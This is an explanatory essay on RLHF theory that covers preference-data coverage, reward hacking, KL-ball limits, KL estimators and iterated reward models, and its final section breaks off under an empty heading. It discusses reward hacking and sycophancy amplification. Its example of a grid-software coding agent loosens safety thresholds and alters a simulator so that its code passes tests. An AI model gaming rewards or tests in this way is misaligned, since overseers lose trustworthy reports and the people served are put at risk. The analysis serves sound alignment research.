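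Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses with 16 shared features and labelled comparisons among 50 of them, leaving out the best response. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning still raised the best response's probability. In a repeat with unrelated responses, DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses without any evidence that they were good. Density ratios alone can therefore overstate how much data a model needs when it generalises well.

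The reward-level result uses a two-stage method. The learner first collects about D²/β² labels on responses from the initial policy, which is enough to estimate every reward to within β. It then tilts the initial policy by the estimated reward, collects the remaining labels on responses from the tilted policy, and fits the reward again. Every policy that matters in the second stage has a density ratio of at most e⁴ ≈ 55 relative to the tilted policy. Poor coverage therefore adds a single term to the sample size instead of multiplying all of it. Whether the effect is also additive under local KL-ball coverage is an open question.

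### Coverage of a single comparison policy

Song and colleagues conjecture that RLHF with a KL penalty can't manage with good coverage of the comparison policy alone. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, show that a chi-squared penalty can. Their algorithm, χPO, makes a small change to DPO's implicit reward:

DPO: β ln w  
χPO: β(w + ln w)

The extra w corresponds to a chi-squared penalty alongside the KL penalty. To represent a reward difference of R, DPO may need a density ratio as large as exp(R/β), while χPO needs only about 1 + R/β. When R/β is 10, these ratios are about 22,000 and 11.

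The guarantee works because the penalty cancels the unknown coverage of the trained policy. The proxy overrates π̂ by at most about ε√C_π̂, while the penalty subtracts βC_π̂. With s = √C_π̂, the difference is εs − βs², which is never more than ε²/(4β). The trained policy's coverage has dropped out. Adding the penalty and reward error for the comparison policy π*, and choosing β well, gives a regret on the true reward of order

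ε√C_π*.

A KL penalty can't cancel the error in this way because a policy can have a very large coverage coefficient even when its KL from the initial policy is small. The worst-case analysis of correlated proxies led to chi-squared divergence for the same reason.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses. With a dataset of 1,000 comparisons, the initial policy gives a safe response half the time, each of two rare responses once in 2,000, and a bad response the rest of the time. The safe response has a true reward of 0.5, one rare response has a reward of 1, and the others have 0. There is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. The learner then can't tell which one is good. Suppose it picks the wrong one:

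| β | DPO: probability of the overrated response | DPO: true reward | χPO: probability of the overrated response | χPO: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1% | 0.46 | 0.2% | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 13% | 0.43 | 0.3% | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.02 | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.00 | 1.2% | 0.49 |

The initial policy's true reward is 0.25, so at small β DPO does worse than no training. With β near 0.15, DPO would reach 0.47, so this example mainly shows that DPO is much more sensitive to β. A more elaborate construction in the paper rules out every value of β for DPO. The paper also proves that adding an imitation term to DPO, the method of *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, does not give this kind of guarantee unless the policy class is convex, a condition language models do not satisfy.

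χPO can't discover what the data don't contain. A policy that always gives the good rare response has a coverage coefficient of 2,000, so 1,000 comparisons guarantee nothing about matching it. The best β also depends on the comparison policy's coverage, which a developer would have to guess. And the theorem relies on the Bradley–Terry model. For general preferences, Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that coverage of a single policy is not enough.

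### Coverage in best-of-n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply the same ideas to methods that select among responses from the initial policy. They prove that a low average error does not ensure low regret, whichever selection method one uses. For any method, there are rewards for which a reward model has a root mean square error of at most ε and the method falls short of some comparison policy by at least

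¼ √C · ε,

where C (at least 16) is the limit on that policy's coverage coefficient. With ε = 0.05 and C = 100, the shortfall is 0.125.

For best-of-n, they bound the regret by roughly

C/n + √n · ε,

leaving out logarithms and the scale of the reward. The first term falls as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include responses as good as the comparison policy's. The second rises because the density ratio can be as large as n. As the KL is about ln n − 1 for large n, the factor √n grows exponentially with KL.

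With the best choice of n, best-of-n still has regret of order (Cε²)^(1/3), whereas the lower bound is of order (Cε²)^(1/2). If Cε² is 0.001, these are about 0.10 and 0.03. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't improve on its ε^(2/3) rate in general. But it matches the lower bound's dependence on ε when the comparison policy's *largest* density ratio is small, provided n is only slightly larger than that ratio.

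The alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, also draws n responses but uses a separate coefficient β to control caution. Its target policy has a density ratio of (score − λ)/β, cut off at zero, where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The policy with the best worst case for a correlated proxy has the same linear shape. With the right β, the method's regret matches the lower bound up to a constant. Increasing n brings the method closer to the target policy without making that policy more aggressive.

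On school mathematics problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while the alternative's did not fall. The theorem is slightly weaker than this result. It guarantees a minimum level of performance that doesn't fall with n, but accuracy above this level can still drop towards it. The ideal β also depends on ε and C, which are usually unknown.

### New comparisons from the current policy

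Developers can also improve coverage by collecting new comparisons as the policy changes. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of DPO that does this in rounds. Each round draws pairs of responses from the current policy, labels them and updates the policy with the usual DPO loss. If the batch is large enough, the update moves the policy closer to the target, so its responses cover the target better and the next batch is more informative.

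On-policy DPO needs about C ln(1/δ) comparisons in total to get within distance δ of the target policy's parameters. Here C measures how well the initial policy covers the features that determine the reward. Any method that uses only responses from the initial policy needs about C/δ² comparisons in the worst case. With C = 100 and δ = 0.01, these are about 460 and 1 million comparisons, ignoring constant factors. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that all policies considered, including the target, are exponential tilts by a weighted sum of known features.

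The initial policy still matters because the first batch must be larger than C. Kim and colleagues also propose choosing some of the responses by an optimal experimental design, which removes the dependence on C and needs only two rounds. Both results require labels that follow the true preferences. When the same AI annotator labels every round, the policy can fit that annotator's errors, even when the new comparisons cover the policy's responses well.

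## Reward hacking in a small neighbourhood and in the full policy set

Some failures of a proxy reward disappear when the policy has to stay near the initial one, and others only get smaller. Telling them apart requires a definition of failure that applies to any set of policies.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies where one has the higher expected proxy reward and the other has the higher expected true reward. Otherwise the rewards are *unhackable*, and switching to a policy in the set with a higher expected proxy reward never lowers the expected true reward. The definition does not depend on the size of the disagreement or on whether training would ever reach the two policies. It is therefore much stricter than the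 definition Laidlaw and colleagues use, which compares only the optimised policy with the initial one.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is the number of clean rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. To raise that proxy, the robot must clean at least one more of the counted rooms, which makes up for the reward lost if it skips the kitchen.

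If the robot can act at random, the two-room proxy becomes hackable too. Cleaning the attic 60% of the time and never cleaning the kitchen gives a proxy reward and a true reward of 0.6. Cleaning the attic half the time and the kitchen every time gives a lower proxy reward, 0.5, but a higher true reward, 1.5.

### Why shrinking the KL ball never removes hackability

A reward is *trivial* on a set of policies if every policy in the set has the same expected reward, and two rewards are *equivalent* if they rank all the policies identically. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies contains an open set, any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on it are equivalent. A set contains an open set if it includes some policy and every policy whose probabilities are close enough to that policy's.

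The proof is short for a single prompt with finitely many responses. Moving from one policy to another changes the response probabilities by amounts that sum to zero, and the expected reward changes in proportion to them. Adding a constant to a reward makes no difference, so subtract from each reward its plain average over the responses. Treat the results as vectors p (proxy) and r (true), with an angle θ between them. If θ is not zero, change the probabilities in the direction

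v = p/|p| − r/|r|.

The proxy reward then rises in proportion to |p|(1 − cos θ), and the true reward falls in proportion to |r|(1 − cos θ). A small enough step stays inside the open set, so the pair is hackable. If θ is zero, r is a positive multiple of p, so the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

In tasks with many steps, expected reward is not linear in the action probabilities. Skalse and colleagues therefore work with *visit counts*, the discounted number of times a policy is expected to take each action in each state. Expected reward is linear in these counts, and an open set of policies produces an open set of counts, so essentially the same argument works.

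A KL ball contains an open set of policies whenever the initial policy gives every response some probability. KL is then a continuous function of the new policy's probabilities and equals zero at the initial policy, so all policies with similar enough probabilities fit within the budget. However small the budget, the proxy and true reward remain a hackable pair unless the true reward equals the proxy times a positive constant, plus an amount that depends only on the prompt, and no real reward model is that accurate. If the initial policy gives some responses zero probability, the condition applies only to the other responses.

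Other restrictions fail in the same way. Skalse and colleagues show that the set of policies whose reward is within any fixed distance of the best achievable contains an open set, as does the set of nearly deterministic policies.

### A small ball limits the size of the harm

Suppose outputs A, B and C have proxy rewards 0, 1 and 2 and true rewards 0, 2 and 1, and the initial policy produces each with probability 1/3. Moving probability ε from B to C raises the expected proxy reward by ε and lowers the expected true reward by ε, for every ε up to 1/3. This move has a KL of about 3ε², so it can lower the true reward by about 0.01 within a KL budget of 0.0003 nats and by about 0.1 within a budget of 0.03 nats.

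Other moves do slightly more damage. If the true reward has standard deviation σ under the initial policy and a correlation ρ ≥ 0 with the proxy, the largest loss at small K, without lowering the proxy reward, is about

σ√(2(1 − ρ²)K).

In the example, ρ is 0.5 and the loss is about √K, which is 0.017 at K = 0.0003 nats. The loss shrinks slowly as the proxy improves. With a correlation of 0.99, the worst loss is still 14% of what it would be with no correlation.

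Skalse and colleagues suggest that their definition may be too strict, and propose counting a disagreement only if the two policies' true rewards differ by more than some tolerance. With that change, a small enough KL ball removes hackability. If the true reward lies in an interval of width R, the earlier bound keeps every policy in the ball within R√(K/2) of the initial policy's true reward, so no two policies in the ball differ by more than R√(2K). For a true reward between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, a budget of 0.005 nats is small enough to remove hackability. But no policy within that budget can improve on the initial policy's true reward by more than 0.05.

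### What an optimiser does inside the ball

Hackability is about which pairs of policies exist, and an optimiser visits only some of them. In the three-response example, exponential tilting by the proxy gives these policies:

| β | Probabilities of A, B, C | Proxy reward | True reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19, 0.31, 0.51 | 1.32 | 1.12 | 0.08 |
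| 1 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 1.58 | 1.15 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.02, 0.12, 0.87 | 1.85 | 1.10 | 0.66 |
| approaching 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

Every KL ball around this initial policy is hackable, but the optimiser raises both the proxy and true rewards up to a KL of about 0.27 nats. Beyond that, the true reward falls back to its starting value.

A pair of true and proxy rewards can be hackable even when no amount of tilting lowers the true reward. Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 10. The proxy ranks every response correctly, but the pair is still hackable, because giving C 20% of the time and A otherwise has a higher proxy reward than always giving B (2 against 1) and a lower true reward (0.4 against 1). Under tilting, the true reward never falls as β decreases, because two rewards that rank responses identically can't have a negative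 covariance under any policy. Skalse and colleagues caution that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking".

A small KL budget doesn't prevent reward hacking if the proxy favours the wrong responses from the start. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that the covariance rule for true reward under tilting also applies to undesirable traits. If the initial policy's responses that agree with a user's mistake score higher on average than its other responses, even the lightest optimisation makes the policy agree with mistakes more often. A smaller budget only makes the increase smaller.

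### Finite sets of policies

The conclusion changes if the policy set is finite. Skalse and colleagues stated that every reward then has a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to it, provided at least two policies differ in their visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the theorem needs the stronger condition that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line.

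Given two policies, a reward can rank the first above the second, rank it below, or tie them. A reward that ties them is trivial, so any two non-trivial rewards rank the policies either the same way or in opposite ways. The same is true of any number of policies along a line, because expected reward only rises, only falls or stays constant along it.

The original proof works with the extra condition. It gradually changes the true reward into its negative, which reverses every ranking. Two policies must tie before their ranking reverses. At the first such tie, the altered reward is unhackable with respect to the true reward but no longer equivalent to it. The path from the true reward to its negative must avoid trivial rewards, which is possible only if the policies are not all on one line.

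In the three-response example, suppose the policy must always give the same response. The proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 1 for A, B and C tie B with C but don't reverse the true order of any pair, so the proxy is unhackable on these three policies. It becomes hackable once the policy can mix responses. Switching from giving B 90% of the time and A otherwise to always giving C raises the proxy reward from 0.9 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 1.8 to 1.

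The finite theorem guarantees that some unhackable proxy exists, but a particular reward model can still be hackable. For example, the proxy 0, 1, 2 is hackable on the same three policies because it puts B and C in the wrong order. A developer who picks among twenty saved checkpoints also has a finite set of policies, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments the later checkpoints had higher proxy rewards and lower gold rewards.

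*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the proxy and the true reward are unhackable on a set of two policies, a reference policy and the policy that maximises the proxy. The maximising policy therefore can't score higher than the reference on the proxy and lower on the true reward. This is the comparison a developer most needs, but the guarantee doesn't cover the policies that training passes through on the way to the maximising policy.

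### The same result for learned world models

A *world model* predicts how an environment responds to actions, so an agent can plan without acting. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a world model *exploitable* if one policy has a higher expected reward than another in the model but a lower one in the real environment. The paper proves that on any policy set containing an open set, every world model is exploitable unless it is trivial or ranks all the policies correctly.

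Expected reward is not linear in a world model's predictions, so the proof compares gradients instead. If the gradients of the two expected rewards point in different directions at some policy, a small step from it can raise one expected reward and lower the other. If the gradients agree throughout a small open set, they agree over all policies. This is because expected reward is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and the behaviour of such a function on any open region determines its behaviour everywhere. So an imperfect model ranks some pair of policies incorrectly in every open region, however small.

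The gradient argument also covers language models, where the hackability theorem may not apply. A network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so the policies it can represent may not contain the open set that the theorem requires. But a small step in the parameters is enough to make the proxy and true reward disagree, unless their gradients with respect to those parameters point in exactly the same direction.

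Restricting to a finite policy set doesn't restore the existence guarantee for world models. The paper's counterexample has two states and three policies. One policy earns the full reward at every step, one earns nothing, and the third always falls in between. Every world model therefore ranks the three correctly, so no non-equivalent pair exists. The counterexample rules out a general theorem but is harmless in itself, since no planning error could change the ranking.

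The paper also measures the size of the disagreement. It calls a world model *ε-exploitable* if two policies exist for which the model and the environment disagree, each by more than ε. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let δ be the largest error in the model's prediction of the next state, measured by total variation distance. No set of policies is ε-exploitable if the effective planning horizon is at most

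½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With ε = 1, or one step's worth of reward, a prediction error of 0.01 allows a horizon of 11 steps and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. Extending the horizon about tenfold therefore requires a model a hundred times as accurate. This guarantee covers all policies because the limit on prediction error applies to every state and action, just as Hong and colleagues' limit on reward error applies to every response.

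### When unlimited optimisation is worse than none

In the three-response example, unlimited optimisation only returns the true reward to its starting value. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives conditions under which the result is much worse. In its setting, an agent knows how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward, where rewards depend only on the outcome. For example, a coding agent manages software for an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests.

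The paper compares the agent with two baselines. The first is a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the true reward, which is useless but benign, like an untrained robot that falls over. The second is a capable agent that maximises an arbitrary reward. This agent is far more dangerous because it can bring about strange outcomes, most of which are bad. The paper calls an agent's performance catastrophic if its expected true reward is below a threshold *a* that lies between the two baselines.

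Let b be the average true reward from maximising an arbitrary reward, plus half its standard deviation. Let q be the *attainability* of outcomes, the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any given outcome, averaged over possible environments. To keep expected true reward at or above a, the proxy must contain at least

(1/q) · [a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))]

nats of information about the true reward.

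The factor 1/q arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. In a simple case, the outcomes fall into 1/q groups and only one group turns out to be attainable. The outcome that the proxy scores highest within a group has to be good for nearly every group, so the designer must supply information about each of them.

The theorem is sound, but the claim that safe proxies need astronomical amounts of data rests on guesses about b and q. With a = 0.5, b = 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. Each comparison supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, fewer than the 15 million used to train the WorldPM models. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger figures, perhaps terabytes to describe each outcome, with millions or billions of outcomes to cover. For the bracketed factor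 alone to reach a terabyte, b would have to be around 2 to the power of −16 trillion.

Like the selection model of Aouad and colleagues, the theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. In a second version, outcomes within known groups can share a reward, and q measures how attainable a whole group is. This weakens the bound if groups are easier to reach than single outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound would barely change in a deterministic environment where similar outcomes are equally attainable.

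### The Goldilocks theorem

Marklund and colleagues then have the agent choose a probability distribution over policies, with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the uniform distribution over the best uninformed policies. They prove that for any positive amount of information, some proxy containing no more than that amount beats the uninformed baseline at some strength of optimisation. They call this *Goldilocks' Law*, because too little optimisation gains nothing and too much is catastrophic.

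The proof constructs the proxy by multiplying the true reward by a small number η and adding independent Gaussian noise to each outcome. Shrinking η makes the proxy's information about the true reward arbitrarily small. When optimisation begins, the expected true reward rises at a rate of η times the variance of true reward among the baseline policies. The only further requirement is that these policies sometimes differ in true reward.

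Earlier calculations showed that independent Gaussian noise slows the gain in true reward without reversing it, so it may seem odd that the same kind of noise can lead to catastrophe here. The difference is whether the noise averages out. Suppose the initial policy gives a good response, with true reward 1, 90% of the time. The other 10% is spread evenly over 1,000 strange responses with true reward 0. The proxy adds independent standard normal noise to each response's true reward, and tilting multiplies each probability by exp(λ · proxy). Averaged over the noise, the results are:

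| λ | True reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.80 |
| without limit | 0.02 |

The good response gets one draw of noise, however often the initial policy gives it, while the strange responses together get 1,000, so one of them almost always has the highest score. Light optimisation stays safe because the initial probabilities still count heavily, and a policy that always gives one particular strange response has a KL divergence of 9.2 nats from the initial policy.

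A developer can't use the Goldilocks theorem to decide how much to optimise a particular proxy. The proxy in the proof is the true reward plus noise. A reward model with systematic errors might covary negatively with the true reward, and light optimisation would then lower the true reward. The theorem gives no value for λ and no lower limit on the improvement, which could be tiny. Its result is also an average over environments and proxies, so optimising a particular proxy could still lower the true reward.

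In this model, uninformed policies are benign because they are incompetent. Language-model training starts from a policy that is already competent, so staying close to it is safe only if that policy already behaves safely.

### Where the true reward turns down

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) explains the turning point geometrically. The visit counts of all possible policies form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and each reward increases in a fixed direction through it. An optimiser that starts in the interior and follows the steepest increase in the proxy reward moves in a straight line until it reaches a face. Along that line, the true reward also rises if the angle between the two rewards' directions is below 90°. At the face, the optimiser has to turn and follow it, and the true reward may fall in the new direction.

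The three-response example has only one step, so the polytope is a triangle of response probabilities. From the centre, steepest ascent moves probability from A to C, which raises both rewards, until A's probability reaches zero. The policy then gives B a third of the time and C two-thirds, with a true reward of 1.33. After that, the proxy can rise only by moving probability from B to C, which lowers the true reward back to 1. The true reward falls because no remaining change improves both rewards, not because the proxy has become less accurate. Under tilting, the true reward peaks lower, at 1.15, because tilting begins to take probability from B while A still has some.

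The same geometry gives a stopping rule. Suppose the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Some possible true reward then falls during a step exactly when

proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ · |p|,

where p is the proxy with its average removed and distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between visit counts. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the ratio on the left keeps falling during training, stopping the first time this inequality holds gives the best worst-case reward on the path. (The pseudocode in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round.)

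In the example, θ is 60° and |p| is 1.41, so the threshold is 1.22. The ratio is 1.41 up to the edge of the triangle and 0.71 along it, so the rule stops exactly at the peak. A developer who believed the angle was at most 25° would set the threshold at 0.60, continue to the end and lose the whole gain. If the proxy were perfect, a developer who allowed for 60° would stop too early and give up a third of the possible gain.

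Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small simulated environments, including grid worlds and randomly generated tasks. They mixed each true reward with another random reward to produce proxies at a range of angles to the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their 30,400 experiments. A theorem by Skalse and colleagues implies that every non-trivial proxy in these experiments was hackable on the full set of policies unless it was equivalent to the true reward. Most hackable proxies therefore caused no fall in the true reward.

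The stopping rule prevented every fall, but the average loss of true reward ranged from about 10% in the random tasks to 44% in a task where the agent has to avoid a cliff. In the random tasks, half the runs lost almost nothing. The loss was smaller when the angle was small.

The rule needs no KL budget, since a limit on the angle constrains the proxy's errors over all policies. Covering all policies also makes the rule hard to apply to language models, because the angle gives every possible response equal weight and nearly all possible responses are meaningless strings of tokens. A reward model could therefore be wrong about most of the answers users would see and still be at a narrow angle to the true reward. The angle could also be wide for a model that was right about every sensible answer.

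## Choosing the centre, the radius and the measure of distance

A guarantee about policies near the initial one depends on the neighbourhood's centre, its radius and the measure of distance. Training code often changes these, and with them the guarantee, in ways that are easy to miss.

### KL, chi-squared and visited situations

Chi-squared divergence increases much more than KL when a policy makes a rare response far more likely. In tasks with many steps, such as the insulin simulation, the distance should also account for the situations the policy reaches.

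The stricter distances are harder to measure. Responses too rare to appear in a sample can dominate chi-squared divergence. When the distance compares the situations the policies visit, the probabilities of those situations are usually unknown, so developers have to estimate the density ratios another way, for example with a second network. Developers can estimate KL using only the two models' probabilities for sampled responses.

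### Equal KL, different behaviour

Gao and colleagues point out that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget. Suppose one prompt in 100 asks for dangerous help, and the initial policy complies with such requests once in 1,000 times. A new policy that complies half the time, and is otherwise unchanged, has a KL of 2.8 nats on those prompts but only 0.03 nats averaged over all prompts. Always opening with "Certainly", as in the earlier example, gives a KL of 2.3 nats, about 80 times as much, and may make the policy no more dangerous.

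The optimisation method also affects how much behaviour can change at a given KL. Best-of-16 has a KL of at most 1.84 nats and never makes a response more than 16 times as likely, so it complies with the dangerous prompts at most 1.6% of the time. A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no such limit on how much more likely a response can become, and with 1.84 nats on the same prompts it could comply 36% of the time. Finding that a KL budget is safe for best-of-n is therefore no evidence that it is safe for PPO.

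### Estimating KL from samples

Training code estimates KL from the new policy's own responses, usually with one of three formulas that John Schulman compared in 2020. Here w is the density ratio, and the numbers are for the first three-response example, where the KL is 0.173 nats:

| Estimator | Formula | Average | Standard deviation of one sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | ln w | 0.173 | 0.57 |
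| k2 | ½(ln w)² | 0.180 | 0.10 |
| k3 | 1/w − 1 + ln w | 0.173 | 0.11 |

k1 is correct on average but noisy, and it can be negative although KL never is. For a Gaussian reward and a tilted policy, one sample of k1 has a standard deviation of √(2K). At 0.02 nats that is 0.2, ten times the quantity itself, and the average of 100 samples would still be negative about 16% of the time.

k2 and k3 are never negative, but k2 is biased. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that OpenAI's InstructGPT used k1 and DeepSeekMath, the model that introduced GRPO, used k3.

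k3 looks like the best of both, but it can fail badly when a policy has almost stopped giving a common response. Suppose the initial policy gives A half the time, and the new policy gives it once in a million and splits the rest evenly between B and C. The true KL is 0.69 nats. Any sample without A gives a k3 estimate of 0.19, and a sample of 1,000 that happens to contain A gives an estimate of about 500. The average over all possible samples is correct, but almost every actual sample understates the distance by more than two-thirds. Here k1 gives 0.69 nearly every time.

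Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, found that the variance of k3 can be unbounded in practice. Their alternative still samples whole responses, but at each position it computes the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions instead of using only the sampled token. This requires no extra computation because the models already produce these distributions. The estimate is correct on average, and its variance is never higher than that of k1. They tested it on GPT-2 models fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. Training with the matching gradient estimate was more stable, and the models appeared more often on the best observed reward–KL curve.

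### A good estimate can give a bad penalty

Training requires the gradient of the KL, and an estimator that is correct on average can still have the wrong gradient. Changing the policy changes both the density ratio of each response and how often that response is sampled. Adding the estimate directly to the loss accounts only for the change in the ratio, while subtracting it from the reward, as PPO implementations commonly do, accounts only for the change in sampling frequency.

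For k1, the first effect averages to zero because probabilities always sum to one. Subtracting k1 from the reward therefore gives the correct gradient, while adding it to the loss gives noise with no restraining force on average. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, worked out four combinations and tested them by training models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems:

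| Estimator | Placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | reward | correct | stable |
| k1 | loss | zero | unstable |
| k3 | reward | biased | collapsed |
| k3 | loss | biased | stable |

The correct combination also gave better results, both on mathematics and on other tasks.

GRPO normally uses the last combination. The penalty's gradient contains the factor 1/w, which cancels the new policy's probabilities and leaves an average over the *initial* policy's tokens. That average is the gradient of KL(π₀‖π) at each token, so GRPO penalises a different distance from the one recorded in the training log.

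The two directions of KL differ most when a policy drops responses. If the initial policy answers a prompt correctly 20% of the time, raising accuracy from 99% to 99.99% by scaling down the probabilities of the wrong answers increases the usual KL from 1.54 to 1.61 nats, but the reversed KL from 3.2 to 6.9. Penalising the reversed KL therefore discourages the policy from abandoning responses the initial policy often gave. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites two papers that recommend k2 instead, because its gradient is unbiased even though its value is biased.

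Another error arises when responses come from a slightly older version of the policy, as they usually do in large training runs. Each response then needs a weight to correct for the change in its probability, but Zhang and colleagues found that GRPO omits this weight from its KL term.

### New reward models over several rounds

In the first round of training, the initial policy is usually the starting point, the reference in the KL penalty and the source of the labelled responses. Later rounds can change each of these separately.

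Gao and colleagues derived the benefit of retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons from their formula for one round, R = d(α − β ln d), where d is the square root of the KL. Split the distance into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model. A round covers d/k and gains

(d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)).

Adding k of these gives

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k),

so the refreshed reward models add βd ln k. Noise that merely lowers the slope is part of α, and refreshing does nothing about it.

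The assumption that distances in d add up holds exactly for repeated tilts by the same Gaussian reward, so four such rounds of 0.5 nats each end 8 nats from the start. If successive rounds change unrelated features of the responses, the KLs add instead and the total is 2 nats.

The formula can't hold for a large number of rounds, k. Setting its derivative to zero shows that k rounds multiply the peak gold reward by k and the KL at the peak by k². With α/β = 3, four rounds would quadruple the peak reward and move the peak from 55 to about 870 nats. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down once rounds become too short.

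*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of training with a 410-million-parameter policy, small proxy reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, with new comparisons on 1,000 instructions in each round. Overoptimisation generally decreased from round to round but never disappeared, and for most methods the improvements shrank after the third round. The formula also assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, in which case rounds of equal length would each add the same amount. The shrinking improvements count against that assumption.

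Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting every round from the original policy was robust, though it limited how far optimisation could go. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. A new reward model can penalise a bad behaviour, but by then the policy may produce few responses without it.

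### Moving the reference policy

Resetting the reference in the KL penalty needs no new labels and sets the measured KL back to zero, but it brings the policy no closer to the responses that labellers compared. In the Gaussian example with four rounds of 0.5 nats, each round could raise the average reward error by at most s, where s is the scale of the error under the initial policy. The limit relative to the initial policy is therefore 4s after four rounds. A developer who resets the reference and still quotes the limit for one round is applying it to the wrong centre. New comparisons of responses from the current policy can support a new local guarantee, but only after someone has checked the reward errors under that policy.

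Moving the reference can still improve training. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) modified DPO and two similar methods to update the reference during training, either by blending in the current policy's weights at every step or by replacing the reference at fixed intervals. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, either version raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 18.2% to between 27% and 28%. On dialogue, responses also scored higher at the same KL from the original policy, which agrees with what Ackermann and colleagues found for PPO.

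A reference that is updated too often follows the policy so closely that it hardly restrains it. On Reddit summaries, a 2.8-billion-parameter model whose reference changed every 512 steps beat ordinary DPO in 47% of comparisons and lost in 42%. With updates every 64 steps, it won in 30% and lost in 60%.

### How much protection a known base gives

The forum discussion *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* asks how much safety comes from staying close to a base policy that behaves well. The opening post imagines a device that brings about whatever outcome its owner describes. Asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building, the device blows up the building. The post suggests that language models are less prone to such solutions than the game-playing systems of the 2010s, perhaps partly because of training methods that limit changes in the distribution of actions.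 A model trained this way would not choose the explosion unless similar strategies had already worked for it. The post concedes that limiting changes in *outcomes* would be better.

One objection, made in a reply, is that the KL term mostly keeps individual sentences natural and does little to restrain long-term plans. The model could still write fluent paragraphs that lead to blatant reward hacking.

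How far each side is right depends on the KL budget. Suppose the initial policy follows some harmful plan once in a million responses. A policy within 0.1 nats of it can follow the plan about 1% of the time, within 1 nat about 10%, and within 10 nats 76%. At 13.8 nats, it can follow the plan every time. Over a 500-token response, 13.8 nats is an average of only 0.028 nats per token, which need not make any sentence look unusual. Staying close to a good initial policy restrains such plans at KLs of a nat or less, but gives little protection at the tens of nats common in RLHF. These are worst cases, and something in training would still have to favour the plan.

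### Setting the radius

Developers can set the radius by the quality of the responses or by the KL itself. In the first approach, they save checkpoints and pick the one with the best held-out reward, or stop training when that reward stops improving. Picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates the chosen checkpoint's quality, so the final estimate needs fresh prompts. Because the peak is broad, it also makes sense to choose the checkpoint with the smallest KL among those scoring within measurement error of the best.

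Such a test gives evidence only about the chosen checkpoint, not about the whole KL ball around the initial policy, because another policy at the same KL might be much worse.

The second approach fixes a target KL and adjusts the penalty to hold it. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* gives the rule from OpenAI's 2019 code. The rule computes the relative error (KL − target)/target, limits it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies the penalty coefficient by one plus a constant times that error. If the constant is 0.1 and the KL stays at twice its target, the coefficient rises by 2% per update and doubles after about 35 updates.

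The adaptive controller depends on the KL estimate. If k3 gives 0.19 nats when the true KL is 0.69, a controller with a target of 0.5 will weaken the penalty when it should strengthen it. The open-source library TRL has removed its adaptive controller, and the open-instruct code now uses a fixed coefficient of 0.05. With a fixed coefficient, the radius depends on the reward's scale and the length of training.

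### Later fine-tuning as movement within a KL ball

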